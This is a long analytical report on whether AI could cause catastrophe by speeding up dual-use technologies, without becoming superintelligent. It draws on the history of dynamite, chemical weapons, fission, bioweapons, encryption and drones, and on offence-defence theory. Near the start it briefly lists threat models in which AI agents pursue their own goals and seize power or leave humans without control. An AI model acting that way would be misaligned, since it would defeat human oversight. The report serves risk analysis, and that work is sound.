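# Dual-Use Technology and Whether AI Can Be Dangerous Without Superhuman Intelligence

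## The question and the terms it turns on

Some existing technologies could do great harm, and people may invent others. Artificial intelligence (AI) may speed up the development of such technologies and give more people access to them. AI could therefore be dangerous even if it never becomes more intelligent than humanity.

This reasoning is called the catastrophic tools argument. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, lays it out premise by premise in a wiki page, *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* (2024). "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk to humanity's survival or its whole future. Several of the other entries in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* depend on machines becoming more capable than people. In one, highly competent AI agents gain power and use it for goals of their own. In another, AI comes to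 dominate humans as humans dominate other animals. In a third, people hand so many decisions to AI systems that make better decisions than they do that they lose control of the future. A catastrophic tool can cause harm without any of this happening, because the harm can come from what a few people do even if people stay in charge of every machine.

Whether that weaker assumption is enough depends a good deal on what counts as superhuman and how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

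### Working definitions

A dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and destructive ends. Nuclear material, for example, can go into a power station or a bomb. The law often uses the term more narrowly. The EU's 2021 export regulation, as summarised by EUR-Lex, the EU's legal information service, defines dual-use items as those with both civil and military purposes. The goods that need an export licence range from nuclear materials to computers, lasers and marine equipment. The civil-military definition fits poorly with a lone poisoner or a criminal gang, whose uses are neither. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries and international bodies advised on, defines dual-use science more broadly, as research that could help in healthcare or energy but could also contribute to, say, a chemical weapon. Here, "dual-use" has that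 broader meaning.

AI is itself dual-use, apart from any other technology it helps to produce. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a pattern-recognition algorithm can spot an intruder on a computer network or help the intruder avoid detection. They think the technology is mostly neutral and that its effects depend on how people develop, deploy and control it.

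The offence-defence balance describes how easy it is to carry out a given kind of attack compared with defending against it. Faked video seems to favour the attacker, because one person with accessible tools can make a clip, while countering it takes detection systems and cooperation among many platforms. According to Bengio and colleagues, when the balance shifts towards defenders, attacks take more resources or do less damage. Corsi and colleagues note that the same AI system can favour offence in one field and defence in another. Any single verdict on how AI affects the balance is therefore suspect.

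Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the help they would otherwise have, such as the internet. If 30 of 100 novices complete a laboratory exercise using a search engine, and 45 of 100 complete it using a search engine and an AI model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. This comparison matters more than the model's own score, because a model could answer every question about a dangerous subject correctly and still provide no uplift if the same people would have found the answers in a library. Uplift also varies with the person. A model may help a beginner greatly and a specialist not at all, or it may help only the specialist because a beginner doesn't know what to ask.

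A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its day. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are examples at the end of 2026. A model can lose this label without losing any of its abilities, because better models appear. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the trained numbers that determine its output, anyone can download and run. BLOOM, a large language model whose makers released both weights and code, is an example. Corsi and colleagues contrast it with GPT-4, which OpenAI first opened to approved developers and then, in stages, to others. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor how people use the model and withdraw access, but it can't do either with copies that outsiders hold.

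### Three levels of AI ability

The lowest level is ordinary human-level help. An AI at this level does what a competent person could do, such as explaining a textbook, correcting a program or translating a manual. It offers no knowledge beyond what people already have. If it is dangerous, that is because millions of people, including those who could never have hired a patient specialist, can now consult one at any hour for very little money.

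Narrow superhuman ability means outperforming the best humans in one field, such as finding software flaws, but not in general. Corsi and colleagues distinguish between depth and breadth of capability. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is deep and narrow, and they write that it could be used both to discover treatments and to design harmful biological agents. Bengio and colleagues define narrow AI as a system designed for one task or a few similar ones, such as playing chess. But a general-purpose model can also have a narrow superhuman ability if it is far better than any human at one task and mediocre at others.

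Superintelligence is an AI that far surpasses humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Other writers set a lower bar. An essay in the magazine Noema describes a general superintelligence as an AI generally better than humans at almost any cognitive task, without requiring a large margin. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), a bill by US legislators Sanders and Casar, sets the bar lower still. It would cover a system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is close to what Bengio and colleagues call artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

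The bill also has an alternative test, which would count as superintelligent any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That may be sensible in a law meant to prevent a disaster, but it doesn't suit the question here. A system weak in most fields and lethal in one could qualify as superintelligent because of the danger alone, so it would be almost true by definition that AI can't threaten humanity without superintelligence. Defining ability separately from danger leaves the question open to investigation.

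In parts of mathematics, the models of late 2026 have passed the human level. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that it was valid. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours".

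Leading models do less well at office work. Epoch AI, a research group, gave them tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In a later round, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the successors of both and four other models, and none met the employee standard. The tasks are a small sample from one small organisation, and poor results on them are weak evidence about skill in any particular dangerous field. But a system generally superior to humans should not struggle with them.

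Bengio and colleagues call this unevenness "jagged". The business professor Ethan Mollick went further and called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", as quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

In this report, "without superhuman intelligence" means without general superiority to humans. A stricter reading, under which the AI cannot be better than humans at anything, would exclude today's frontier models, which already exceed humans at some tasks. The looser reading, however, combines two different claims. If a model found a dangerous technique that no human could have found, that would support the view that catastrophe does not require superintelligence, but it would not show that a cheap and patient tutor would have been enough.

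### Three sizes of harm

"Catastrophe" covers events that differ in size by a factor of a million. The smallest category in this report is a mass-casualty event, which kills or injures thousands or even millions of people but does not destroy the wider civilisation.

The threshold for civilisational devastation is much higher. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers the possibility that some future invention will by default ruin the civilisation that makes it. Bostrom sets the threshold at the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. At today's population, the first criterion means about 1.2 billion deaths. A disaster could meet the second while killing comparatively few people directly, for instance through a lasting breakdown of the systems on which production depends.

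Bostrom deliberately set the threshold below extinction. He wanted to know what sort of disaster would justify drastic preventive measures, including far more surveillance and much stronger global government. He reasoned that people who dislike such measures might still accept them to avoid a disaster short of extinction, such as a nuclear holocaust. His paper also defines a stricter version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe, which means either the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent ruin of its prospects.

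Extinction, the largest scale of harm, requires that no viable group of people survive anywhere, including in remote communities and shelters. That makes it a different kind of problem for an attacker than smaller-scale harm. The Noema essay treats extinction as a separate threshold even for a hostile superintelligence, and describes checkpoints along any path to it that would warn people the danger was becoming more pressing.

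An argument that holds for one scale of harm can fail for another. If a tool let one person kill 10,000 people, a hundred such attacks would kill a million, or roughly 0.01% of humanity. They would be among the worst crimes in history, but reaching Bostrom's threshold by deaths alone would take about 120,000 attacks. This arithmetic doesn't apply to anything that spreads by itself, such as a contagious disease, because the harm is no longer proportional to the number of attacks, which is one reason the kind of tool matters so much. AI Impacts records the objection that technologies catastrophic enough to threaten extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI. That objection could be entirely right without reducing the danger of mass casualties.

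### Three routes to harm

The most obvious route is deliberate misuse, where someone uses AI to cause harm on purpose. For example, an attacker might ask a model for help with a cyberattack on a hospital.

In an accident, nobody intends the harm. AI Impacts argues that we should expect more accidents because faster discovery leaves more very powerful technologies in circulation. A laboratory might use AI to develop a valuable but hazardous microbe and then accidentally release it. The AI in this case did what its users asked, so accidents include more than what Bengio and colleagues call malfunctions, in which a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. A malfunctioning AI agent with access to dangerous equipment could also cause an accident.

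Conflict between states is harder to classify, because governments deliberately build and use weapons, yet none of them has to want the outcome. Bostrom gives the example of a military technology that makes war more destructive and increases the advantage of striking first. Two states that would both prefer peace may then each come to fear waiting. AI Impacts includes a similar argument among its ten, that competition can make each well-meaning party's best strategy risky for everyone, as with nuclear weapons in the twentieth century. AI could contribute by producing a weapon that favors striking first, or by making one side think its rival is about to have one.

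Wider access affects these differently. It means more people could misuse the technology, or cause an accident through carelessness or bad luck. States already have money and expertise, so for them the more important change may be how quickly they gain a new capability and which state gains it first.

### What a judgement needs

Whether an advance is dangerous depends on how destructive the tool is, how many people can use it, how many of them want to, and what defenders gain from the same advance.

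Bostrom observes that the more damage a single incident does, the harder it can be to cause and still threaten civilisation. A weapon that could end a civilisation is alarming even if very few people have it, whereas one that destroys a building threatens civilisation only if enormous numbers of people use it.

Only a small share of the people who could use a destructive technology want to. Bostrom calls the extreme cases the "apocalyptic residual", meaning actors who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. Even a tiny share can matter. In an invented example, if one person in a million is willing to use a certain weapon and 10,000 people are able to, the expected number of attackers is 0.01, so in all likelihood there is none. If AI raises the number of able people to 10 million, the expected number is 10. This calculation assumes that willingness and ability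 are unrelated, which may well be false. The years of training needed to master a difficult weapon could weed out the people most inclined to use it, or give them time to change their minds. If so, easier access would add more danger than the calculation suggests.

The same AI can also help defenders. If they stopped nine attacks in ten before and stop 99 in 100 with its help, they have cut the attackers' success rate to a tenth. But if the number of attackers has also grown a thousandfold, expected successes still rise by a factor of 100. To stay level, the defenders would have to stop 9,999 attacks in every 10,000. If wider access had increased the number of attackers less than tenfold, the same improvement in defence would have left everyone safer. The argument doesn't determine which case applies to a real technology.

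For accidents, the relevant factor is the rate of mistakes rather than the share of people who wish to do harm. For states, it is how strongly the situation rewards striking first.

The gain to defenders is probably the easiest of the four to overlook. AI Impacts notes that if AI supplies more general cognitive labour, it should speed up work on both protection and weapons. But Corsi and colleagues mention that communities with poor internet connections, little technical expertise or language barriers may be exposed to AI-driven attacks and unable to use AI against them. Timing also matters. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability opens when someone discovers an easy way to cause the harm, and it can close when protection becomes reasonably affordable. If an excellent defence arrives five years after the weapon, anyone with the weapon may still be able to use it until then.

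## What earlier dual-use technologies did, from dynamite to consumer drones

A five-year wait for a defence is short by historical standards. Sixteen years after Alfred Nobel patented dynamite, Britain passed a law to punish people for preparing to misuse explosives. The treaty that bans chemical weapons outright took effect 82 years after the first large gas attack of the First World War. Neither delay brought a civilisation close to collapse, and the reasons differ by technology.

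Earlier dual-use technologies differed in who could get hold of them. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism, distinguishes closed from open innovation in *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020). In closed innovation, governments pay for weapons that are expensive, rare and difficult to build, and they restrict who may work on them. In open innovation, a technology spreads through commerce, and ordinary people adapt it to uses its inventor never had in mind. Nuclear fission is the clearest closed case, and dynamite and consumer drones are the clearest open ones. Chemistry, biology and encryption have been some of each.

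### Dynamite

Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 as a safer alternative to his earlier product, the liquid explosive nitroglycerine, which was much stronger than black powder but dangerous to move. Lundström's *Alfred Nobel's dynamite companies* reports that explosions destroyed the first American factory three years after it opened. Dynamite was as powerful as nitroglycerine but easier to transport and handle. The Science History Institute's *Alfred Nobel* credits it with speeding up the construction of roads, tunnels and canals worldwide.

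Dynamite spread very fast. Output at Krümmel, Nobel's plant near Hamburg, rose from 11 tonnes in 1867 to 3,150 tonnes in 1874, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Amount of Dynamite Produced in Krümmel*. Within ten years Nobel had a stake in 16 explosives factories in 14 countries. He couldn't stop others from making dynamite, because patents fully protected it only in Britain, and only in the later 1870s. *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of Cronin's book *Power to the People* with her response, mentions as many as 125 varieties. In Oregon anyone could buy dynamite for 36 cents a pound.

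Armies had little use for dynamite because it was too unstable and too shattering for long-range artillery, so its new destructive power went mainly to small groups. In 1881 the Russian revolutionaries of Narodnaya Volya ("People's Will") killed Tsar Alexander II with it. Hammes (2020) writes in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* that Cronin's team collected reports of 1,291 bombings, the vast majority of them within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. Stiles (2023), in *SWJ Book Review − Power to the People*, gives the distance as 200 miles and applies it to Europe. On either figure, attackers probably used explosives made and sold nearby. But factories also stood near mines and industrial towns, which had more people and more labour conflict, so we can't tell from distance alone how much the supply of explosives mattered.

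The death toll was modest for a weapon so easy to obtain. *Anarchist Terrorism and Global Diasporas, 1878–1914* (Jensen 2015) counts more than 220 dead and over 750 injured in real or alleged anarchist attacks outside Russia. Including Russia, where the violence surged after the 1905 revolution, the dead may number over 1,000. That is roughly 30 a year worldwide, counting shootings and stabbings as well as bombings. The Wall Street bombing of 1920 killed 30 people by Hammes's count and 40 by Stiles's. The political effect was far out of proportion to the number of deaths, because the victims included five heads of state or their consorts and three heads of government.

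The limited power of each bomb and the small number of people who wanted to plant one kept the death toll down. Difficulty getting explosives did little to stop bombers.

Governments hesitated to restrict dynamite because railways and mines depended on it. Britain already licensed explosives factories and stores when Irish republicans began bombing its cities in the early 1880s. On 9 April 1883 a much harsher bill passed both Houses of Parliament in a single night. The Spectator's *News of the Week* listed provisions including 14 years' penal servitude for preparing to commit a felony and a burden of proof that fell on the accused. Lord Salisbury said the bill was drawn in a panic. Apart from wartime controls, the United States had no federal licensing system for explosives until 1970, a century after dynamite reached the market. The Department of Justice's *Federal Explosives Statutes* links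 the accompanying criminal penalties to bombings in the late 1960s.

Hammes, following Cronin, writes that regulation reduced bombings in Europe, while attacks continued in the less regulated United States, which had 216 anarchist and union bombings between 1867 and 1934. Cronin also credits cooperation between police forces. Jensen (2009), in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, gives more weight to economic, social and political change, and to a deliberate effort by governments to play down the threat. The two accounts overlap, since Hammes also says the American bombings stopped only when the country dealt with the grievances behind them. Europe and the United States differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of regulation.

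Cronin's larger question is why dynamite caught on with violent groups when rival explosives such as guncotton and gelignite didn't. She argues that such groups look for weapons that are cheap, simple, portable, easy to hide and effective. It also helps if the weapon is a powerful symbol and works well alongside other new technologies, as dynamite did with the telegraph and the mass-market newspaper, which carried news of each attack around the world. Deborah Avant, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, objects that almost all of these traits also make a technology useful for good purposes. The list may help regulators predict which technologies violent groups will adopt, but a government that restricted everything cheap, simple and portable would restrict most of what people want to buy.

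### Industrial chemistry

The German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. By common estimates, fertiliser made this way grows the food of nearly half the world's people. Haber also advised the German military to use chlorine as a weapon, as the medical review *Ophthalmic Manifestations of Chlorine Gas Exposure* notes.

Germany released chlorine at Ypres, Belgium, on 22 April 1915. By the end of the war, armies had released some 124,200 tonnes of chemical agents, which killed more than 90,000 soldiers, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2020). That is about 1.4 tonnes per death, and these deaths were around 1% of all military deaths in the war. Commanders hoped gas would end the deadlock in the trenches. It never did, but *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* describes it as an important tactical weapon.

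Only states with a chemical industry could fight with gas, and that industry gave them a head start because the first agents were well-known commercial chemicals. Gas masks arrived within months, and those without them suffered most. Russian soldiers, who had few masks, made up more than half of those killed by gas.

Legal control took much longer. The Hague declaration of 1899 had already banned projectiles designed to spread poisonous gas, but it failed completely. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons but let states make and stockpile them, and many signatories reserved the right to retaliate in kind. By the 1970s and 1980s about 25 states were developing a chemical weapons capability, according to *Chemical Weapons*, a history by the UN's disarmament office. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, added a ban on production and a system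 of inspections. In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared, which did not cover any weapons they had kept secret. Syria joined the convention in 2013, just after a UN mission had investigated the gas attack at Ghouta, and investigators later identified those responsible for further chemical attacks in the country.

The worst peacetime chemical disaster was an accidental gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984. It killed at least 3,800 people, far more than all chemical terrorism has killed.

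### Nuclear fission

Fission supplies about 9% of the world's electricity, from over 400 reactors, and reactors also make isotopes for medical diagnosis and treatment. *Strategic Latency Red White Blue* (2019), a volume from the US weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, uses fission as the standard example of a dual-use technology. Fission bombs were far more destructive than earlier weapons. Two of them killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945. The world's arsenals held about 70,000 nuclear warheads at their peak in the 1980s and still hold about 12,000.

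In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. As of 2026, nine countries have them, and no terrorist group ever has. Cronin, in *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, attributes the limited spread of such technologies to the capital they need, the difficulty of developing them, and secrecy.

Of these, secrecy was probably the weakest. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from spies. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources alone, and its experts judged the result credible. The physicists had no way to build it, because a bomb needs fissile material, which hardly exists in usable form in nature. Producing that material took about nine-tenths of the money spent on the wartime Manhattan Project,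 which employed around 125,000 people at its peak.

Libya had the money and some of the information needed to build a nuclear bomb, including design documents it bought from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. But when it gave up its weapons programme in 2003, it still had no bomb and no significant stock of bomb material. The plants that make this material are large, costly and hard to hide, so inspectors and intelligence agencies have something to look for. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima.

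Limited access to material restrains newcomers but not the states that already have a stockpile. No defence can reliably stop a large missile attack, so those states have relied on deterrence, in which each side holds back because it expects retaliation. Deterrence works poorly against someone who doesn't care about surviving.

### Biology, Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination wiped it out, with the last natural case in 1977. The knowledge that helps people defeat a disease can also help them spread one, and for decades those who tried were mostly states. Japan used disease against Chinese civilians during its war in China, and the highest estimates of the death toll are in the hundreds of thousands. The Soviet Union later built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands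 of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, before any group outside government had carried out a large biological attack. But it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme after joining.

Small groups have achieved much less, even when well funded. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement whose leader predicted an apocalyptic war, had about 10,000 members in Japan and probably more in Russia. Estimates of its assets go as high as $1 billion. It recruited university-trained scientists, bought equipment through its own companies, and worked for years with little interference from the police. It began a biological programme around 1990 and released material several times, but these releases caused no known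 deaths.

Aum Shinrikyo's chemical weapons programme did more harm than its biological one. By published estimates, it cost up to $30 million. The group used sarin, a nerve agent that German chemists had discovered in 1938 while looking for pesticides. Members released it in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The two attacks killed about 20 people. More than 5,000 sought medical treatment after the second, though many of them had little or no exposure. At the highest estimate, the group spent about $1.5 million for each person it killed in these attacks. A month after the subway attack, a truck bomb built by two men killed 168 people in Oklahoma City.

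Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, drew on interviews with the group's imprisoned members. They concluded that chemical weapons are probably more accessible than biological ones to terrorists who want mass casualties. They also found that the group's strict hierarchy helped it start and fund its programmes but distorted how it developed and judged them. These findings offer only limited reassurance, because the chemical work improved over time despite repeated accidents, and the subway attack was a hurried attempt to disrupt a police raid.

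The anthrax letters of 2001 look like the opposite case. Someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators in September and October. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax for about two decades at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, one person with the right training and laboratory did what a rich organisation with many staff had failed to do. The death toll is a poor guide to what the sender was capable of, because the sender warned readers in the letters and told the first recipients to take penicillin.

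Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist who interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, offers an explanation that covers both cases. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she argues that biological weapons programmes have struggled less to get information and materials than to use them. Much of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and can't fully put into writing. This knowledge often belongs to teams as well as individuals, so a programme can lose it when a team breaks up. Soviet scientists needed years to reproduce one site's results at another, even with written protocols and help from experienced colleagues.

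The other half of her argument concerns organisation. Teams learn by talking freely, staying together and admitting failure, whereas a secret programme separates people to limit what each of them knows and promotes the loyal over the competent. Secrecy therefore makes a covert group less skilled, and this would apply to terrorists at least as much as to states. Aum Shinrikyo fits this description well. Ivins's case, on the FBI's account, also fits her argument, because he did not need to create an organisation and already worked in one that had spent decades building up the skill.

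Ouagrham-Gormley's thesis explains well why past programmes disappointed their sponsors, and its cases come from several very different countries. It is weaker as a forecast, because few programmes are known and a secret success that nobody ever used would be missing from the record. Tools also change. Laboratory work that once needed a specialist can become a routine procedure or a service for sale, though Ouagrham-Gormley replies that new techniques require tacit skills of their own. Her argument depends on expertise being hard to pass on, so it would lose force if something new could teach it much better than a manual does.

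Governments imposed controls quickly after an attack. Japan banned making or possessing sarin within about a month of the subway attack. The United States tightened its rules on dangerous pathogens in 2002 and set aside $5.6 billion for vaccines and treatments in 2004.

### Public encryption

Until the 1970s, strong encryption belonged almost entirely to governments. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. British government mathematicians had made much the same discovery some years earlier but kept it secret. Encryption now protects bank payments, medical records and private conversations. In 2016 WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for more than a billion users, so that even the company could not read their messages.

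Encryption has done harm indirectly, by letting criminals, terrorists and abusers communicate without being wiretapped. It also made a new crime practical, ransomware, in which attackers scramble a victim's files and demand payment to restore them. In May 2017 one ransomware program, WannaCry, hit over 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and led British hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with organised crime, had about 60,000 users when European police hacked it in 2020. The operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests by mid-2023.

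The US government tried hard to contain strong encryption, which it classed as a munition under export rules. It spent three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, who had released a free encryption program in 1991, before dropping the case. It also proposed a chip that would keep a spare key for the authorities, but almost nobody wanted it. By 2000 it had relaxed most of the export rules. Such controls only work on things that are hard to copy, and a published method is easy to copy. The police adapted by attacking phones and services, as with EncroChat, instead of trying to break the encryption itself.

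Encryption is the only one of the six technologies that is purely information. It spread to billions of people without a disaster, but its main effect is to protect secrets, so its record is weak evidence about information that would help someone build a weapon.

### Consumer drones

Small drones inspect crops and power lines, film weddings and help rescuers search for missing people. DJI's Phantom, the first mass-market ready-to-fly model, went on sale in 2013, and by the mid-2020s Americans had registered about 800,000 drones.

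Violent groups caught up within a few years. In 2017 ISIL, the jihadist group that then held parts of Iraq and Syria, flew 70 drone missions in 24 hours and almost stopped Iraqi forces from moving, according to Hammes. The Iraqis could respond only with small-arms fire, which rarely worked. Hammes also describes separatists who used small drones to destroy four Ukrainian ammunition depots between 2015 and 2017. Cronin notes that insurgents seldom adopt the newest technology and instead find unexpected uses for what is already common.

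States have been the most harmful users of drones so far. In the war in Ukraine, both armies have flown enormous numbers of small drones, many of them based on hobby designs. UN human rights monitors counted 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025, and drones have killed far more soldiers. Outside war zones, drones have killed very few people, but they can easily cause disruption. Reported sightings at London's Gatwick airport in December 2018 affected about 1,000 flights, and the police never found the culprit.

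Range, payload and battery life limit what one small drone can do, and jamming or nets can stop many drones. Each side in Ukraine has had to keep changing its methods because the other adapts within months. Civil regulation has been slower. The United States began requiring owners to register drones at the end of 2015. In 2024, 11 years after the Phantom's release, it began enforcing a rule that most drones broadcast their identity.

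Jennifer Spindel, another reviewer in the roundtable, points out that DJI's drones sent location data back to the manufacturer, whereas Nobel had no idea who used his dynamite. A maker with that kind of connection can in principle notice misuse and intervene. The connection also gives some buyers a reason to avoid the product, and the US military stopped using DJI's drones in 2017.

### Whether the balance ever shifts

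These cases seem to support a general argument for calm. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, plots worldwide war deaths per capita from 1400 to 2013. The figures vary widely from year to year but show almost no long-run trend, although the period runs from swords and horses to tanks and bombers. He also notes that the cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s without cyberattacks overwhelming the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude, and he sees no matching change in biological attacks. He argues that anyone who expects AI to be different needs to provide a lot of evidence.

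Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold the territory it takes, and a hacker needs good security too. A technology that makes attack easier therefore helps and threatens the same people, and the balance of power may hardly change. Defenders also spend more when more is at stake, which adds to the stability. If a new weapon threatens something valuable, its owner will buy any protection that costs less than the expected loss. The death rate could then stay steady while the cost of staying safe rises sharply.

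The main reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, accepts that the lack of a trend is interesting but denies that war deaths measure the balance. The balance is normally a relation between two particular opponents, often over a particular territory. Strong defence can even increase deaths by making wars longer, as in the trenches of the First World War. A better measure might be how much territory the strongest powers hold, which has grown enormously over human history. The reply also points out that attackers need only a temporary advantage. They have conquered or wiped out many states, which did not benefit when the balance later recovered.

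The two sides interpret the extremes of the same graph differently. Tabarrok says that no later technology pushed war deaths far outside the range seen between 1400 and 1650. According to the reply, conflicts killing over 100 people per 100,000 were unknown before 1600 and occurred several times a century afterwards. Both can be true because the Thirty Years' War, one of the deadliest in the series, ended in 1648, so the rise in the worst wars mostly disappears if the baseline ends in 1650 instead of 1600. A commenter on the reply suggests the rise may also be due to wars in the 1600s being local and happening at different times, while the world wars involved much of the planet at once, even though the earlier wars could be just as deadly for the countries involved.

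The graph is almost useless for assessing the danger from small groups. If anarchist attacks killed about 30 people a year in a world of 1.6 billion, that was around 0.002 deaths per 100,000. They could have become a hundred times deadlier without visibly changing a series in which major wars kill tens or hundreds per 100,000. In comments on Tabarrok's essay, Ben Stewart cites improvised explosives as a cheap way for terrorists to do great damage, and Wei Dai observes that someone who wants to destroy the world with a disease is not also a defender. Tabarrok's explanation for stability therefore doesn't apply to the case that worries people most.

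A flat record can also hide a large risk of a rare event. Suppose the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since 1945. There would still be about a 44% chance of going 81 years without one, so the peaceful record can't rule out a risk of that size. The writer Gwern argues in the same comments that physicists conceived of nuclear weapons far more destructive than any that states deployed, and that these don't appear in the data because no sane government had a use for them. Probably fewer than ten governments have ever been able to build such weapons, which is a tiny sample from which to infer that nobody would.

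Tabarrok is right that confident predictions of a shift have a poor record, and most of the six cases support him. The exception is fission, which changed how much an attacker could destroy in an afternoon. Humanity's safety since then has depended on the scarcity of fissile material and the restraint of the few who had it.

### How far the record bears on expertise

In all six cases, destructive use fell well short of what was technically possible, but for different reasons. Fissile material was scarce. Gas was needed in industrial quantities and worked badly against prepared troops. Biological weapons required skills that even rich organisations struggled to develop. Almost anyone could get dynamite or drones, but the harm was limited because each device had a small reach and few people wanted to use them destructively. Strict controls usually followed a shocking attack rather than the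 invention itself.

AI differs from these technologies because it supplies advice or labour, which may help its user with any of the others. Written instructions have long done some of this. Randall Law, in his introduction to the roundtable, mentions the handbooks that helped to spread dynamite among violent groups. But a manual can't answer questions or look at a failed attempt and suggest what went wrong.

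The effect of better advice should therefore depend on the main obstacle in each field. Advice does not produce fissile material, as the young physicists at Livermore showed, and it adds little to a weapon that is already simple to use. It could matter most in biology and chemistry, where a shortage of skill has been a major barrier to misuse. We can't tell from this history whether AI can replace practical experience, but researchers have since tested that in laboratories.

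Removing one obstacle may also change the danger less, or more, than it seems. Take an invented project with five difficult steps, each with a 30% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the project succeeds about once in 400 attempts. Advice that doubled the chance at every step would raise that to about one in 13, a 32-fold increase. Now add a sixth step that advice can't help with, such as obtaining a material that only one group in a hundred manages to get. The increase is still 32-fold, but success goes from about one in 41,000 to one in 1,300. The remaining bottleneck keeps each group's chance of success low, but the overall danger also depends on how many groups try and how much harm one success would do.

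## Modelling whether attack or defence gains, 1978 to 2019

The calculation above leaves out anyone trying to stop the attack. Since the 1970s, scholars of international relations have debated whether new technology helps attackers or defenders more, first for armies and later for software.

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in 1978 that states are less secure when attack is easier than defence. He started from the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. If a country that fears invasion buys tanks, its neighbour can't be sure they are only for defence and buys some too, so the first country may end up no safer than before. This buying stops fairly soon if defence has the advantage, because each country can offset the other's purchases by spending less than the other did. If offence has the advantage, each has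 to spend more than the other did, and a state that expects war also has a reason to strike first.

Jervis thought it also mattered whether others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress can't be used to invade, so a state can build one without alarming its neighbours. Others often can't make this distinction with dual-use technology. A program that finds software flaws looks the same whether its owner means to repair or exploit them.

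Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, called Jervis's article one of the most influential in international relations in 25 years. Other scholars used the theory to explain arms races, alliances and the outbreak of the First World War, but to test it they needed a way to measure the balance between attack and defence.

### The trouble with measuring the balance

In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed measuring the balance between attack and defence as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to beat $1 million of defending forces, the balance is 3:1 and defence has a large advantage. They treated the benefit of striking first, which Jervis had included in the balance, as a separate concept.

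*Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) surveys the objections to this and earlier definitions, including that many weapons can serve both attack and defence, that leaders often misjudge which has the advantage, and that they may deliberately change the balance to suit their plans. Critics also said that Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio mixes up the balance with power and skill. The dispute continued in the letters pages of the journal *International Security*, where Davis, Finel and colleagues challenged the theory's defenders in *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory* and received replies.

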